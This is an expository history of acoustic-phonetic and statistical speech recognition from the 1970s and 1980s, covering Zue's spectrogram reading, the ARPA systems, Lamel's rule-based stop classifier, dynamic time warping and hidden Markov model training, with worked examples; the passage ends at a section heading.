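# Victor Zue's acoustic-phonetic speech recognition and the statistical methods that overtook it

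## Speech sounds, spectrograms and the recognition problem in the 1970s

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of speech into written words by machine. From the early 1970s to the end of the 1980s, researchers in the United States pursued it in two main ways. Some, including Victor Zue of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how speech sounds appear in the acoustic signal and tried to turn what they learned into rules for a computer. Others, most prominently at IBM, wrote programs that calculated their numerical settings from recordings of speech and contained little hand-written phonetic knowledge. By the end of the 1980s, programs of this second kind had the best results in the common tests of the US defence research agency.

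Both groups started from the same difficulty. A microphone delivers one continuously varying wave, without the spaces between words or the separate letters found in print. Fluent speakers run most words together, and many single words contain a silence. In "packing", for example, the sound stops briefly while the tongue blocks the air for the middle consonant. A recognizer therefore has to find where the words begin and end while also identifying them.

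### Speech sounds and how they change

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language. "Pea" and "bee" differ only in their first sound, so /p/ and /b/ are two phonemes of English (the slashes mark phonemes). In a vowel, the vocal folds produce a buzz, and the throat and mouth act as a tube that strengthens some of the buzz's frequencies. These resonances of the tube are called formants and are numbered F1, F2, F3 from the lowest. Moving the tongue, jaw or lips changes the shape of the tube and shifts the formants, which is why F1 and F2 largely identify a vowel.

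A speaker makes a stop consonant by closing the vocal tract completely and then releasing it. English has six stops. The closure is at the lips for /p/ and /b/, at the ridge behind the upper teeth for /t/ and /d/, and at the soft palate for /k/ and /g/. The first stop in each pair is voiceless and the second is voiced. A useful clue to the difference is voice-onset time, the interval between the release and the start of vocal-fold vibration. It is long in "pea", where a puff of breath fills the gap, and short in "bee".

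None of these properties stays fixed. The tongue starts moving towards the next sound before it finishes the present one, so neighbouring sounds alter each other, an effect called coarticulation. In "did you", for example, the first word ends in a clear /d/ and the second begins with a "y" sound when they are spoken separately. In fluent speech the two sounds merge into the consonant at the start of "judge", roughly "didju", and a program that searched for a /d/ followed by a "y" would find neither. Lamel (1988), in *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*, an MIT doctoral thesis that Zue supervised, concluded that phoneticians can learn about such variation only from fluent speech. Much of the pioneering work had used simple syllables and isolated words.

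### How a spectrogram is made

The usual tool for this study is the spectrogram, a picture of speech with time running across, frequency running upward and energy shown as darkness. The first spectrographs, of 1946, passed the sound through a bank of electrical filters and recorded the average energy that came out of each. By the 1980s a computer did the same job with a short-time Fourier transform:

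X(n, ω) = Σₘ w[n − m] · x[m] · e^(−jωm)

Here x is the digitized speech, n is the moment of interest and ω is a frequency. The window w is zero except over a brief stretch around n, so the sum measures how strongly that frequency is present in that stretch. Lamel used a window of 6.7 milliseconds, moved it one millisecond at a time, computed 128 frequencies between 0 and 8,000 Hz, and converted the results to shades of grey.

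A short window locates events precisely in time but blurs neighbouring frequencies together. It produces a wide-band spectrogram, equivalent to using filters 300 Hz wide. A longer window produces a narrow-band spectrogram, equivalent to using 45 Hz filters, which separates the individual harmonics of the voice and so suits the measurement of pitch, but smears brief events. Spectrogram readers mostly prefer the wide-band kind. The blurring helps them because it merges the harmonics into broad dark bands that follow the formants. A stop appears as a blank gap followed by a thin vertical spike at the release. An /s/ appears as a patch of grey noise high in the picture, and voiced sounds show fine vertical striations, one for each pulse of the vocal folds.

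Stress and intonation are hard to see in a spectrogram, and certain weak consonants leave almost no mark, so Lamel printed extra curves beside it. One curve showed how often the sound wave crossed zero, a rate that rises in noisy sounds even when they are faint.

### Reading "consequence"

Lamel worked through one short utterance from left to right to show how a reader gets from such a picture to a word. The utterance begins with the burst of a stop consonant. Voicing starts about 90 milliseconds later, a long delay filled with breath noise, so the stop is voiceless. The burst has two peaks of energy, one near 1,600 Hz and the other at almost three times that frequency. Just after the release, only the air in front of the closure resonates. It behaves like a tube closed at one end and open at the other, whose first two resonances are in the ratio of one to three. A first resonance of 1,600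 Hz corresponds to a tube about five centimetres long, which puts the closure well back in the mouth, at the soft palate, so the first sound is /k/.

A vowel follows, with a high F1 and a low F2, something like the vowel of "father". Then the upper formants vanish abruptly and a weak resonance near 250 Hz remains, which marks a nasal consonant. It is much less clear which nasal it is. F3 rises into the nasal, which counts against both /m/ and the "ng" of "sing". But F2 should climb towards 1,800 Hz before an /n/ and fall before an /m/, and here it hardly moves. Lamel ranked /n/ first, /m/ second and "ng" third, and moved on without settling on one.

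The next sound is easy to identify. It has strong noise, nearly all of it above 4,000 Hz, which is produced by forcing air through a narrow gap near the front of the mouth. A shorter cavity ahead of the gap makes the noise higher in frequency. That leaves /s/ or /z/, and /s/ is more likely because there are no voicing striations.

After a short vowel, F2 and F3 come together, which is typical of a front vowel beside a /k/ or /g/, and a silence follows. The clues to this second stop conflict. Its voice-onset time of about 50 milliseconds is compatible with either consonant. The lack of voicing during the closure suggests /k/, but the lack of breath noise after the release suggests /g/. The formants then show a /w/. Stops usually have longer voice-onset times before such sounds, so 50 milliseconds may be short for a /k/, which makes /g/ more likely. But /gw/ is rare in English, and a /k/ can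 lose its breath noise in an unstressed syllable, which this one seems to be. Lamel kept both candidates. The rest is a neutral vowel, a nasal that is probably /n/, a brief silence and another /s/.

The result was a string of sounds with two or three candidates in several positions. Only "consequence" matched it in a dictionary of 20,000 words. Lamel had first used knowledge of how English sounds look on a spectrogram and which sounds can occur next to each other, and then a word list, without using grammar or meaning.

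That example was only an illustration, though, and a fairly easy one. The utterance was a single word, so its boundaries were already known, and it was a long word, which few others resemble. When short words occur in running speech, one uncertain vowel can leave several sentences possible. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a listener who is unsure whether one word is "till" or "tell" and whether another is "rings" or "brings". Four phrases are then possible, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings", and each further uncertainty multiplies the number.

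### The ARPA project, 1971 to 1976

The largest American effort of the decade aimed to control that multiplication with knowledge from outside the signal. In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a five-year programme to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department. The group wanted to apply many more sources of knowledge to speech, and discussed six levels of knowledge, from the acoustic to the semantic (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*).

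The goal was a system that would accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a narrowly defined task. It should run in a few times real time on a fast computer of the day, with less than 10 percent semantic error. This error measure was deliberately lenient, since a system could get words wrong if it still produced the same database request as the correct sentence would have. That is why the project was called Speech Understanding Research. Paxton (1977), in *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, used "speech-understanding system" for one that relies heavily on grammar, meaning and context.

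Carnegie Mellon University built two of the main systems, one of which was Hearsay-II. It consisted of independent programs called knowledge sources, each of which proposed one kind of unit, such as syllables, words or phrases. They wrote rated guesses to a shared store called the blackboard, and a scheduler chose which guess to extend next. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, divided the labour similarly, but a central control program called the parts directly.

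Harpy, the other Carnegie Mellon system, had a simpler design. According to Erman and colleagues, a compiler turned the grammar into a network of permitted word sequences and replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations. It then applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet, as when "did you" becomes "didju". The network for 1,011 words had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Every path through it was a pronunciation of a sentence the grammar allowed. Harpy worked through an utterance from start to finish, scoring paths against the speech and dropping at each step those that scored too far below the best. With this technique, called beam search, it usually had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes.

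Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results of September 1976, which follow. The fourth system came from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next, so a higher figure generally means a harder task.

| System | Task | Branching factor | Test sentences | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | document retrieval | 33 | 184 | 5% |
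| Hearsay-II | document retrieval | 33 and 46 | 22 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | travel planning | 196 | 124 | 56% |
| SDC | data retrieval | 105 | 54 | 76% |

Harpy beat the 10 percent target and was also the fastest of the four. The rest of the ranking is somewhat uncertain. HWIM allowed roughly six times as many possible next words as Harpy, and nobody knows how Harpy would have done on travel planning. Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences, so its 9 percent represents two sentences. Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems were compared on the same task and test data. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, attributed Harpy's advantage to a search that needed little enough computation to keep doubtful paths for longer, better rules for word junctions, and more debugging.

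In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 award speech, Jelinek, the former head of IBM's speech group, ranked Dragon above Harpy, calling it "clearly the best" of the project's recognizers. Dragon was an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, first demonstrated in 1974, which treated speech as a chain of hidden states with probabilities attached. The error figures do not support Jelinek's claim, which makes better sense as a judgement about which idea had a future. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reported that Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, averaged over a range of tasks. Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, got 69 percent wrong but was five to ten times faster. Harpy's 5 percent comes from a more lenient measure on a different test, so it is not exactly comparable. Still, Harpy was the system that met the specification, and it did so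 partly by reusing Dragon's design. According to Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, it kept the idea of a single network but left out the transition probabilities.

Jelinek makes a second slip in the same speech. He illustrates the 1970s project with sentences about cruisers, submarines and home ports from the "Resource Management" task, which belongs to DARPA's tests of the 1980s. *The DARPA 1000-word resource management database for continuous speech recognition* (Price, Fisher and colleagues, 1988) describes the recordings. The systems of 1976 dealt with the tasks in the table above.

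### How much the signal could supply

The project rested on a widespread belief, which Lamel traces through the literature, that the acoustic signal alone could not determine what a speaker had said. Coarticulation was thought to blur individual phonemes so badly that syntax and semantics had to supply the missing information. Spectrograms seemed to support this view. The Swedish phonetician Gunnar Fant, who thought them worth reading, conceded in 1962 that no researcher claimed to read them fluently.

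Hearsay-II's word-spotting stage, which worked upward from the sound, proposed only about 75 percent of the words the speaker had said. The ratings placed a correct word, on average, between fourth and fifth among some 20 wrong ones for the same stretch of speech. Much of the remaining recognition depended on the grammar. In one experiment on 34 utterances, Erman and colleagues varied the vocabulary and the grammar separately. Under a tight grammar, increasing the vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 raised semantic error from 5.9 to 11.8 percent. Loosening the grammar while keeping the 250-word vocabulary raised it from 5.9 to 20.6 percent.

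However, these figures measure what one program got out of the signal, so they can't establish whether the signal lacked information or the program missed it. Lamel's reading of "consequence" used clues, such as the spacing of two peaks in a burst, that a crude sound classifier could easily miss. Zue, who had attended the project's meetings, thought the weakness lay in the analysis and that better phonetics was the remedy. At the end of the decade, he set out to show how much phonetic information the signal contained by reading spectrograms himself.

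IBM's researchers came to the same meetings as guests and did not compete. They wanted to recognize speech with little help from a restrictive task, which was the main aid the project relied on. Their program would get the missing phonetic knowledge from recordings rather than from rules written by hand. It would estimate how probable each pattern of sound was for a given string of words, and use those probabilities to weigh conflicting clues like those in the second stop of "consequence".

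## Zue's spectrogram reading and the attempt to write it as rules

Klatt and Stevens (1973) tried reading spectrograms of unknown sentences at MIT before Zue did. In *On the automatic recognition of continuous speech*, they served as their own subjects and labelled 19 sentences from five talkers, sound by sound. They labelled 33 percent of the sounds fully and correctly and another 40 percent only partially, as when a reader recognizes a stop but cannot tell which one. They got 17 percent wrong and missed the remaining 10 percent. They then had a computer search a list of 200 words for matches. Most searches failed to return the right word, but after long sessions with the program each of them identified 96 percent of the words. The short word list evidently made up for much of what the labels lacked, which fitted the belief that the signal alone was not enough.

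The set-up may have made the reading harder than necessary. Lamel writes that Klatt and Stevens looked at each sentence through a 300-millisecond window, which they moved once from left to right to avoid guessing whole words. The window also hid the rest of the sentence, which a reader needs to judge what counts as a high formant or a strong hiss for that voice.

### One expert reader

By the late 1970s Zue had practised reading spectrograms for at least 2,000 hours (Lamel also gives a figure of 2,500 to 3,000). In experiments that Cole, Rudnicky, Zue and Reddy published in 1980, he labelled 499 segments in 23 sentences spoken by two men. A segment is the stretch of signal that belongs to one sound. He saw each sentence whole and could give up to three labels for a segment. Three trained phoneticians transcribed the same sentences. For about 85 percent of the segments, at least one of Zue's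 labels matched at least one of the phoneticians'. The phoneticians also agreed with each other about 85 percent of the time.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Zue could see speech as well as phoneticians could hear it. Zue had up to three guesses and three answer keys to match them against. When only his first choice counted, he matched one of the phoneticians on 67 percent of the segments. That was still much better than earlier readers had done, and better than the sound classifiers in the speech recognizers of the time. But the test had one reader and two male talkers, so it can't show how well other people would read spectrograms or how well Zue would read other voices. He also saw whole sentences, so guesses about words may have helped.

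In 1978 Zue taught spectrogram reading to five graduate students in a course at Boston University. After about ten hours of training, they worked as a group on five sentences and got 51 percent of the segments right with their first choice, or 83 percent with three choices. A year later his colleague Stephanie Seneff read 49 sentences, discussing each one with him afterwards, and improved from 60 to 69 percent. These results may have mattered more for computing than Zue's own score, because if he could explain the skill to a student, he could perhaps write it down for a machine.

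### Five readers and 299 talkers

Lamel ran a much broader test, though only on stop consonants. She cut 615 short pieces out of recorded sentences by 299 talkers. Each piece contained a stop, sometimes one neighbouring consonant, and the vowel on either side, so no one could rely on grammar or meaning. Zue and four colleagues, all of whom had taught MIT's spectrogram-reading course, identified the stops from spectrograms. Listeners without phonetic training identified the same stops by ear.

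| Position of the stop | Readers | Stops | Correct by eye | Correct by ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of syllable, alone | 5 | 263 | 78% | 91% |
| Start of syllable, after /s/ or /z/ | 2 | 102 | 82% | 82% |
| Start of syllable, before /l/, /r/ or /w/ | 1 | 51 | 73% | 86% |
| Later in syllable, alone | 3 | 153 | 73% | 83% |
| Later in syllable, after a nasal | 1 | 46 | 78% | 90% |

The third row also includes the consonants at the start of "chain" and "Jane", which look much like /tr/ and /dr/. The range of 85 to 97 percent for listeners in Lamel's summary comes from a larger set of stops, whereas the table compares both groups on the same stops.

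Readers did well across hundreds of unfamiliar voices, but usually worse than ordinary listeners. The tie in the second row is doubtful because one of the two readers gave joint first choices for more than half the stops, and Lamel counted an answer as right if either choice was correct. Lamel also included extra stops that listeners found difficult. On the more representative stops, the gap between readers and listeners was wider in four of the five positions.

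In about 70 percent of the cases where readers made a mistake, at least one listener had made the same one, which suggests that both groups were using much the same information. Compared with listeners, readers had the most trouble telling where in the mouth the speaker had made the closure. They were right about 90 percent of the time, against 98 percent or more for listeners. Lamel thought the spectrogram itself might be partly responsible, because it does not process sound as the ear does.

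Researchers have recently returned to spectrogram reading as a test for AI. *Seeing isn't Hearing* (Loakman, James and Lin, 2025) gave vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, the spectrogram of a single synthetic word and four possible transcriptions. The openly available models tested scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Further training on examples raised some scores, but the models did about as well without the picture, so they had probably learned regularities in the answer options. One of the researchers, a phonetician, got 75 out of 100 right. The test did not include the large reasoning models of the time, and much stronger models have appeared since.

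Training on far more speech gives a very different result. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM can Read Spectrogram*, gave a language model spectrograms as numbers, not pictures, and trained it on about 64,000 hours of transcribed English. Without being told what a /p/ looks like, it got 7.1 percent of words wrong, averaged over eight public test sets. A version with a separate, pretrained speech-processing component got 5.6 percent wrong, though on the company's own tests the gap between the two designs shrank as the training data grew. The model could also use patterns in how sentences are usually worded, so these error rates don't measure only how well it reads the signal.

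### Letting the dictionary narrow the choice

Zue's group wanted to give the computer explicit rules based on how experts read spectrograms. A paper by Zue and Lamel in *Speech Recognition*, a progress report to DARPA (Zue 1986), describes readers as first sorting sounds into broad kinds and then using detailed clues to eliminate candidates. A computer could do the same, searching a dictionary between the two steps for words that fit the broad pattern. Seeing that a sound is a stop is much easier than seeing which stop it is, and if only a few words fit, the computer needs to make only the distinctions that separate them.

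Shipman and Zue tried this in 1982 on a dictionary of 20,000 words. They replaced every sound with one of six classes: vowels, stops, nasals, liquids and glides (sounds like /l/ and /w/), strong fricatives (hissing sounds like /s/), and weak fricatives (like /f/). "Speak" and "steep" both become strong fricative, stop, vowel, stop. Huttenlocher and Zue report in *Phonotactic and Lexical Constraints in Speech Recognition* that about a third of the words had a pattern no other word shared. The largest group of words sharing a pattern had about 200 members, so even in the worst case the pattern ruled out 99 percent of the dictionary.

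The average group had only about two words, which makes the method look better than it was. Many groups contained a single word, and these pulled the average down, but about 44 percent of the words belonged to groups of six or more.

Huttenlocher and Zue then tested what would happen if the machine could not classify every sound. With 20 percent of the sounds left unclassified, the largest group grew from 210 words to 346, while the share of unique words stayed at 32 percent. They admitted that real errors would not be spread so evenly. A bigger worry was that speakers drop sounds altogether, as in the many ways of saying "international". Most dropped sounds are in unstressed syllables, so Huttenlocher and Zue tried keeping only the word's stress pattern and the sound classes in its stressed syllables. The largest group was then 291 words, compared with 3,717 when they kept only the unstressed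 syllables. Speakers pronounce stressed syllables most reliably, and these syllables also best identify the word.

All of this assumed that words were spoken separately and that the classifier rarely reported sounds that were not there. Zue's report also describes a test of Huttenlocher's automatic classifier on 300 sentences from 30 speakers. Using four classes, it labelled about 82 percent of the segments correctly, but its rate of inserting segments that were not there was 64 percent. Huttenlocher reduced these insertions substantially by adding statistics on which classes tend to follow which.

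### The first set of rules

For the fine distinctions, Zue and Lamel began with single stop consonants at the start of a word, between two vowels. They wrote an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge stored as if-then rules. Its general procedure for drawing conclusions from the rules came from MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program.

The rules identified a stop by determining whether it was voiced and whether its closure was labial (at the lips), alveolar (behind the upper teeth) or velar (at the soft palate). One rule classified a stop as voiced if its voice-onset time was short and the next vowel was not the weak, neutral one at the start of "about". Another did so if there was voicing during the closure, known as prevoicing. A lack of prevoicing did not show that a stop was voiceless, because voiced stops in English often lack it.

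Other rules had to allow for coarticulation. A high-frequency burst usually points to an alveolar stop, but /k/ also has one before a vowel made at the front of the mouth, as in "key". Under the rules, a high-frequency burst was therefore strong evidence for an alveolar stop, and also for a velar stop such as /k/ if a front vowel was next to it.

Zue and Lamel adjusted the rules on 100 stops and tested them on 100 others. The program identified 88 percent of the first set correctly and 84 percent of the second, while human readers got 90 and 92 percent. Zue and Lamel attributed the program's drop to "lack of experience", meaning that there were clues and rules it did not yet have. The test was fairly easy, since 45 of the 64 speakers appeared in both sets.

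The program had human help in reading the spectrograms. It used 26 acoustic features. Software made many of the measurements, but a person checked them and corrected the mistakes. Zue and Lamel were open about this. They wanted to test the rules, and measurement errors would have made the rules harder to judge.

### How the later program identified a /p/

MYCIN's procedure starts from a possible conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. Spectrogram readers mostly work in the opposite direction, from what they see to a shortlist, so Lamel built a new program that kept a running ranking of all the candidates. The new program also covered all five positions in the table above.

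Each rule added or subtracted 0.8 for strong evidence, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for weak. Lamel printed the full working for a /p/ between two vowels like the one in "pit". A person looked at the spectrogram and entered the acoustic observations by typing yes, no, maybe or can't tell in answer to questions such as whether the release was aspirated (followed by a puff of breath). The program looked up the vowels and the stop's position in the syllable.

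| What the person reported | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-onset time of 30.6 ms | none: neither short nor long | |
| No prevoicing | voiceless +0.5 | voiceless 0.5 |
| Aspiration | voiceless +0.8 | voiceless 1.3 |
| Burst spread over all frequencies | labial +0.8 | labial 0.8 |
| Burst weak compared with the vowel | labial +0.5 | labial 1.3 |
| F2 of the first vowel falls over 200 Hz into the stop | labial +0.8, alveolar +0.2, velar −0.5 | labial 2.1 |
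| F2 of the second vowel stays level | labial −0.5 | labial 1.6 |
| F3 of the first vowel falls into the stop | labial +0.5 | labial 2.1 |
| Lower edge of the aspiration drops towards the stop | labial +0.5 | labial 2.6 |

The voice-onset time fell in the uncertain middle range, so the program relied on prevoicing and aspiration to judge voicing. Nearly all the evidence on place pointed to a labial stop, because a release at the lips is typically weak and spread out, and closing the lips lowers the formants. Only the level F2 in the second vowel counted against it. The program finished with voiceless at 1.3 and labial at 2.6, which makes a /p/. Its second choice was /t/, with alveolar at 0.2. These scores are sums of points that Lamel chose by hand, not probabilities.

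### Results

Lamel tested the program on 94 easy stops, which every listener and reader had identified correctly. It got 12 wrong, although its second choice was right for nine of those. On 80 harder stops, which at least one person had got wrong, it made 23 errors. It did worst on single stops later in a syllable, getting only 67 percent of the easy ones right.

These are decent results for a few pages of rules, but the comparison with people needs care. The program scored 88 percent on the 94 easy stops, where the human score is 100 percent by definition. A person supplied the program's observations, and for stops after /s/ or /z/ it also received the identity of that consonant. The material was not entirely new either, because the stops came from the reading tests and Lamel had studied the readers' notes and mistakes while designing the rules.

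When people unfamiliar with the program described the spectrograms of 24 of the easy stops, it still got 88 percent right. This was reassuring because it suggested that the program's accuracy didn't depend heavily on who described them.

Lamel also tested how much the points mattered, using the older rules from 1986, moved into the new software, and the 100 stops on which she and Zue had adjusted them. The error rate was 15 percent with the original strengths, 27 percent when every rule counted equally, and 30 percent on average with random strengths. Small random changes to the scores, up to 0.2 in either direction, made no significant difference. Some clues therefore deserved more weight than others, but the exact numbers were not critical. Because the rules had been adjusted on these same stops, the experiment does not show how well the chosen strengths would work on new speech.

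### Why the rules were so hard to write

Lamel had expected the work to be easier. She thought the main obstacle was that experts do more than they can explain. She recorded reading sessions and went through every error with the person who had made it. Readers can say which clues led to an answer, but their explanations leave out much of how they reached it.

This was clearest when clues conflicted. A reader sometimes finds the burst convincing enough to ignore the formants. Lamel's program added up the evidence and rarely ignored any of it. She did not know how to write a rule for when to disregard evidence, because nobody understood when experts did so. The experts' judgement was not always sound, either. In two of Lamel's examples, the same reader saw a burst that looked alveolar and formants that looked velar. The reader trusted the burst both times and was right only once. Lamel later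 pointed to small differences between the two spectrograms, but by then she knew the answers.

A working recognizer would also have had to find the visual features in the spectrogram automatically. Formants were particularly difficult because they can merge or fade, and the movement that identifies a stop may last only 30 milliseconds. People can often follow that movement by eye, but formant-tracking programs were unreliable despite years of effort. To get around this, Leung and Zue treated the spectrogram as an image and outlined the dark bands using edge detection, a technique from computer vision. Zue's report also includes this work. A recognizer using these outlines identified 83 percent of 112 vowels correctly. However, the vowels came from eight men and were all spoken between a /b/ and a /t/, so the test included little of the variation that makes fluent speech difficult to recognize.

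The number of rules also grew. Lamel wanted the program to use definite observations before doubtful ones, but the software had no way to state that as a general principle. She had to write many rules twice, with a lower priority for the doubtful version, and might have to make any later change in both. Almost every question to the user also needed its own rule, and getting the program to ask sensible questions in a sensible order took more time than anything else. The great attraction of an expert system was that anyone could read the knowledge in it, but Lamel conceded that some of the knowledge in hers had become obscured.

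The rules covered only six stops and two similar consonants, in short extracts already cut out of the sentence. Lamel doubted that rules alone were the best way to build a complete recognizer for continuous speech and suggested using them to check the output of other methods in limited tasks.

Zue and Lamel had set the numerical boundaries in the rules, between "short" and "long" or "high" and "low", by looking at graphs of their measurements. In 1986 they wrote that statistical techniques could set these boundaries more accurately once they had more data. IBM's researchers were already estimating almost every number in their recognizer statistically.

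## How the statistical recognizers learned from recorded speech

The simplest way to use recorded speech is to store it and compare new words with it. This method, called template matching, requires very little knowledge of phonetics. It was popular from the late 1970s through the mid-1980s, according to the MIT lecture notes *Dynamic Time Warping & Search* (2003). The statistical recognizers use a modified form of its central calculation.

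### Matching stored words

Rabiner and Levinson (1981), in *Isolated and Connected Word Recognition*, describe a template system at Bell Laboratories. It cut each word into overlapping 45-millisecond stretches, starting a new one every 15 milliseconds, and reduced each stretch to a short list of numbers, called a frame, that described its spectrum. The series of frames for one word formed a template. To recognize a new word, the program measured its distance from every template and chose the nearest.

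Two recordings of a word rarely line up frame by frame, because people speak at different speeds and don't stretch every part of a word equally. The program therefore had to find the best alignment. Picture a grid with the frames of the new word along the bottom and those of the template up the side. An alignment is a path from the bottom left corner to the top right. If d(n, m) is the distance between frame n of the new word and frame m of the template, the smallest total distance for any path that reaches this point is

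D(n, m) = d(n, m) + min[D(n − 1, m), D(n − 1, m − 1), D(n − 1, m − 2)]

A path can stay on the same template frame, move to the next one, or skip one. The program fills in the grid column by column, which lets it find the best path without listing every path. This technique is called dynamic programming, and its use on speech is called dynamic time warping. The Bell system also forbade a path to stay on the same template frame twice in a row, so a template could not be stretched to more than double its length. Sakoe (1978) called this kind of limit a slope constraint in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*.

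The method worked very well with one speaker and distinctive words. Rabiner and Levinson list an accuracy of 97.3 percent for 200 Japanese city names. Accuracy was only 88.6 percent for the letters of the alphabet and the ten digits, a much smaller vocabulary, because many letter names sound alike.

Speech from many speakers was harder to recognize. Rabiner (1978), in *On Creating Reference Templates for Speaker Independent Recognition of Isolated Words*, pointed out that an average of very different pronunciations may resemble none of them. He grouped similar recordings of each word, made up to two templates per word, and discarded the rest. On 54 computer terms spoken by eight new people, this was 85 percent accurate, compared with 77 percent when every recording went into the templates. In a later Bell test on letters, digits and three commands, accuracy rose from about 62 percent with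 one template per word to 79 percent with twelve.

At twelve templates per word, a 5,000-word vocabulary would need 60,000. Every new word would also need new recordings, since the templates for "pea" and "peak" have nothing in common. Rabiner and Levinson extended their method to strings of digits spoken without pauses, but misplaced word boundaries already caused a large share of the errors on isolated words.

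Time warping can also lose information. Suppose that every frame is either "noise" or "voicing", that the template for "pea" is noise, noise, voicing, and that the one for "bee" is noise, voicing. A new word with the frames noise, noise, voicing fits both templates perfectly, because the program can stretch the one noise frame of "bee" over two, which removes the difference in voice-onset time. A designer can penalize stretching, but Picone (1990), in *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, noted that there was no specific method for finding the best penalties. A hidden Markov model (HMM) instead uses probabilities, which a program can estimate from recordings.

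### Dragon and the IBM formula

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats speech as the output of a chain of states. At each step the model is in one state, emits a sound, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. Every move and every sound has a probability. The recognizer receives only the sounds and has to infer the states, which is why they are called hidden.

Dragon, the early Carnegie Mellon recognizer, used one large network of such states. The thesis that describes it, Baker's *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), gives a search rule much like the one for time warping. Dragon multiplied probabilities and kept the largest result, whereas a template system adds distances and keeps the smallest. The network included the grammar and the pronunciations, a design Harpy reused, so a single search covered every permitted sentence and every way of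 stretching it.

Baker tested Dragon on 102 utterances from five tasks with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It recognized 83 percent of the words correctly, but by Baker's formula, the largest network took about 180 times the length of an utterance to process it. The extra computation let Dragon avoid early guesses, so an unclear sound could not cause the rest of the search to go wrong.

IBM started its speech group in 1972, partly because it wanted new uses for computing power. Jelinek came from Cornell University for a summer job and was soon running the group. By his account, only four of its members then knew anything about speech. He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, which studies how to recover a message from a noisy transmission, and they treated speech recognition as a problem of this kind. The speaker's words W go in, the sound A comes out,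 and the recognizer looks for the words that are most probable given the sound. By Bayes' rule,

P(W|A) = P(A|W) P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same whichever words the recognizer considers, so P(A) can't affect the choice, and the recognizer picks the words W that maximize P(A|W)P(W). The acoustic model supplies P(A|W), the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words. The language model supplies P(W), the probability of the words before any sound is heard. Hearsay-II had to combine ratings from separate programs, but in the statistical recognizers both kinds of evidence were probabilities, and the formula fixed how to combine them.

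### Choosing between "pea" and "bee"

In an invented example, an HMM for the start of a word has two states. The "release" state emits noise with probability 0.8 and voicing with probability 0.2, and the "vowel" state emits noise with probability 0.1 and voicing with probability 0.9. The model starts in the release state and ends in the vowel state, which it never leaves. The release state repeats with probability 0.5 in the /p/ model and 0.2 in the /b/ model, and the two models are otherwise identical.

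If the recognizer observes noise, noise, voicing, only two paths through the /p/ model are possible. The path that assigns the second frame to the release gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144, and the path that assigns it to the vowel gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036.

| Path | /p/ model | /b/ model |
|---|---|---|
| release, release, vowel | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| release, vowel, vowel | 0.036 | 0.058 |
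| Total | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The long release favours /p/, in agreement with Zue and Lamel's rule about voice-onset time. But suppose the language model gives "pea" a probability of 0.4 and "bee" 0.6. Multiplying these by the acoustic probabilities gives 0.072 for "pea" and 0.090 for "bee", so the recognizer chooses "bee". The language model can decide a close case like this one, but one more frame of noise would be strong enough evidence to outweigh it and change the choice back to "pea", at about 0.030 to 0.018.

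The model handles duration crudely. With a repeat probability of 0.5, a release is most likely to last one frame, and each additional frame halves the probability. Real releases don't follow this pattern. To address this, Picone describes giving each state an explicit distribution of durations or building it from several smaller states.

### One step of training

So far, 0.5 is only a guess. To improve it, a program needs recordings and their transcripts, but nobody has to mark where the release ends. Suppose the three frames came from a recording of "pea". The program can't determine which path is right, so it weights each by its share of the total. The first gets 0.144/0.18 = 0.8 and the second gets 0.2.

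On the first path, the model stays in the release once and then leaves, making two moves from that state. On the second path, it leaves immediately, making one move. The expected number of stays is 0.8, and the expected number of moves is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The new probability of staying is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. With this value, the model gives the recording a probability of 0.182, slightly higher than before.

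The program repeats the step until it brings no further improvement. When there are many recordings, the program first adds up the counts from all of them, so long releases in the "pea" recordings raise the /p/ model's figure and short ones in the "bee" recordings lower the /b/ model's. The program sets both figures from the recordings, whereas Lamel chose the strengths of her rules by hand.

The same counting gives new values for the sound probabilities. With only this one recording, neither path has any voicing in the release, so the new probability of voicing there would be zero. Paul (1990) notes in *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* that a zero stays zero through all later training. The model would then assign zero probability to a "pea" whose first frame was voiced. Training needs enough speech to include the less common cases, or some way of keeping their probabilities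 above zero.

This procedure is called the forward-backward algorithm. Schwartz, Chow and Makhoul (1983), in *Research in Continuous Speech Recognition*, described its use at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that had built HWIM. They planned to get starting values from about 100 carefully labelled sentences, then train on a larger collection with phonetic transcriptions but no marked boundaries. They warned that the algorithm finds only a local maximum, a set of values that no small change would improve, though a very different set might fit better. A better fit to the training speech also doesn't guarantee fewer recognition errors. Paul mentions training methods that also take the wrong answers into account, but they needed much more computation.

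### From artificial sentences to Tangora

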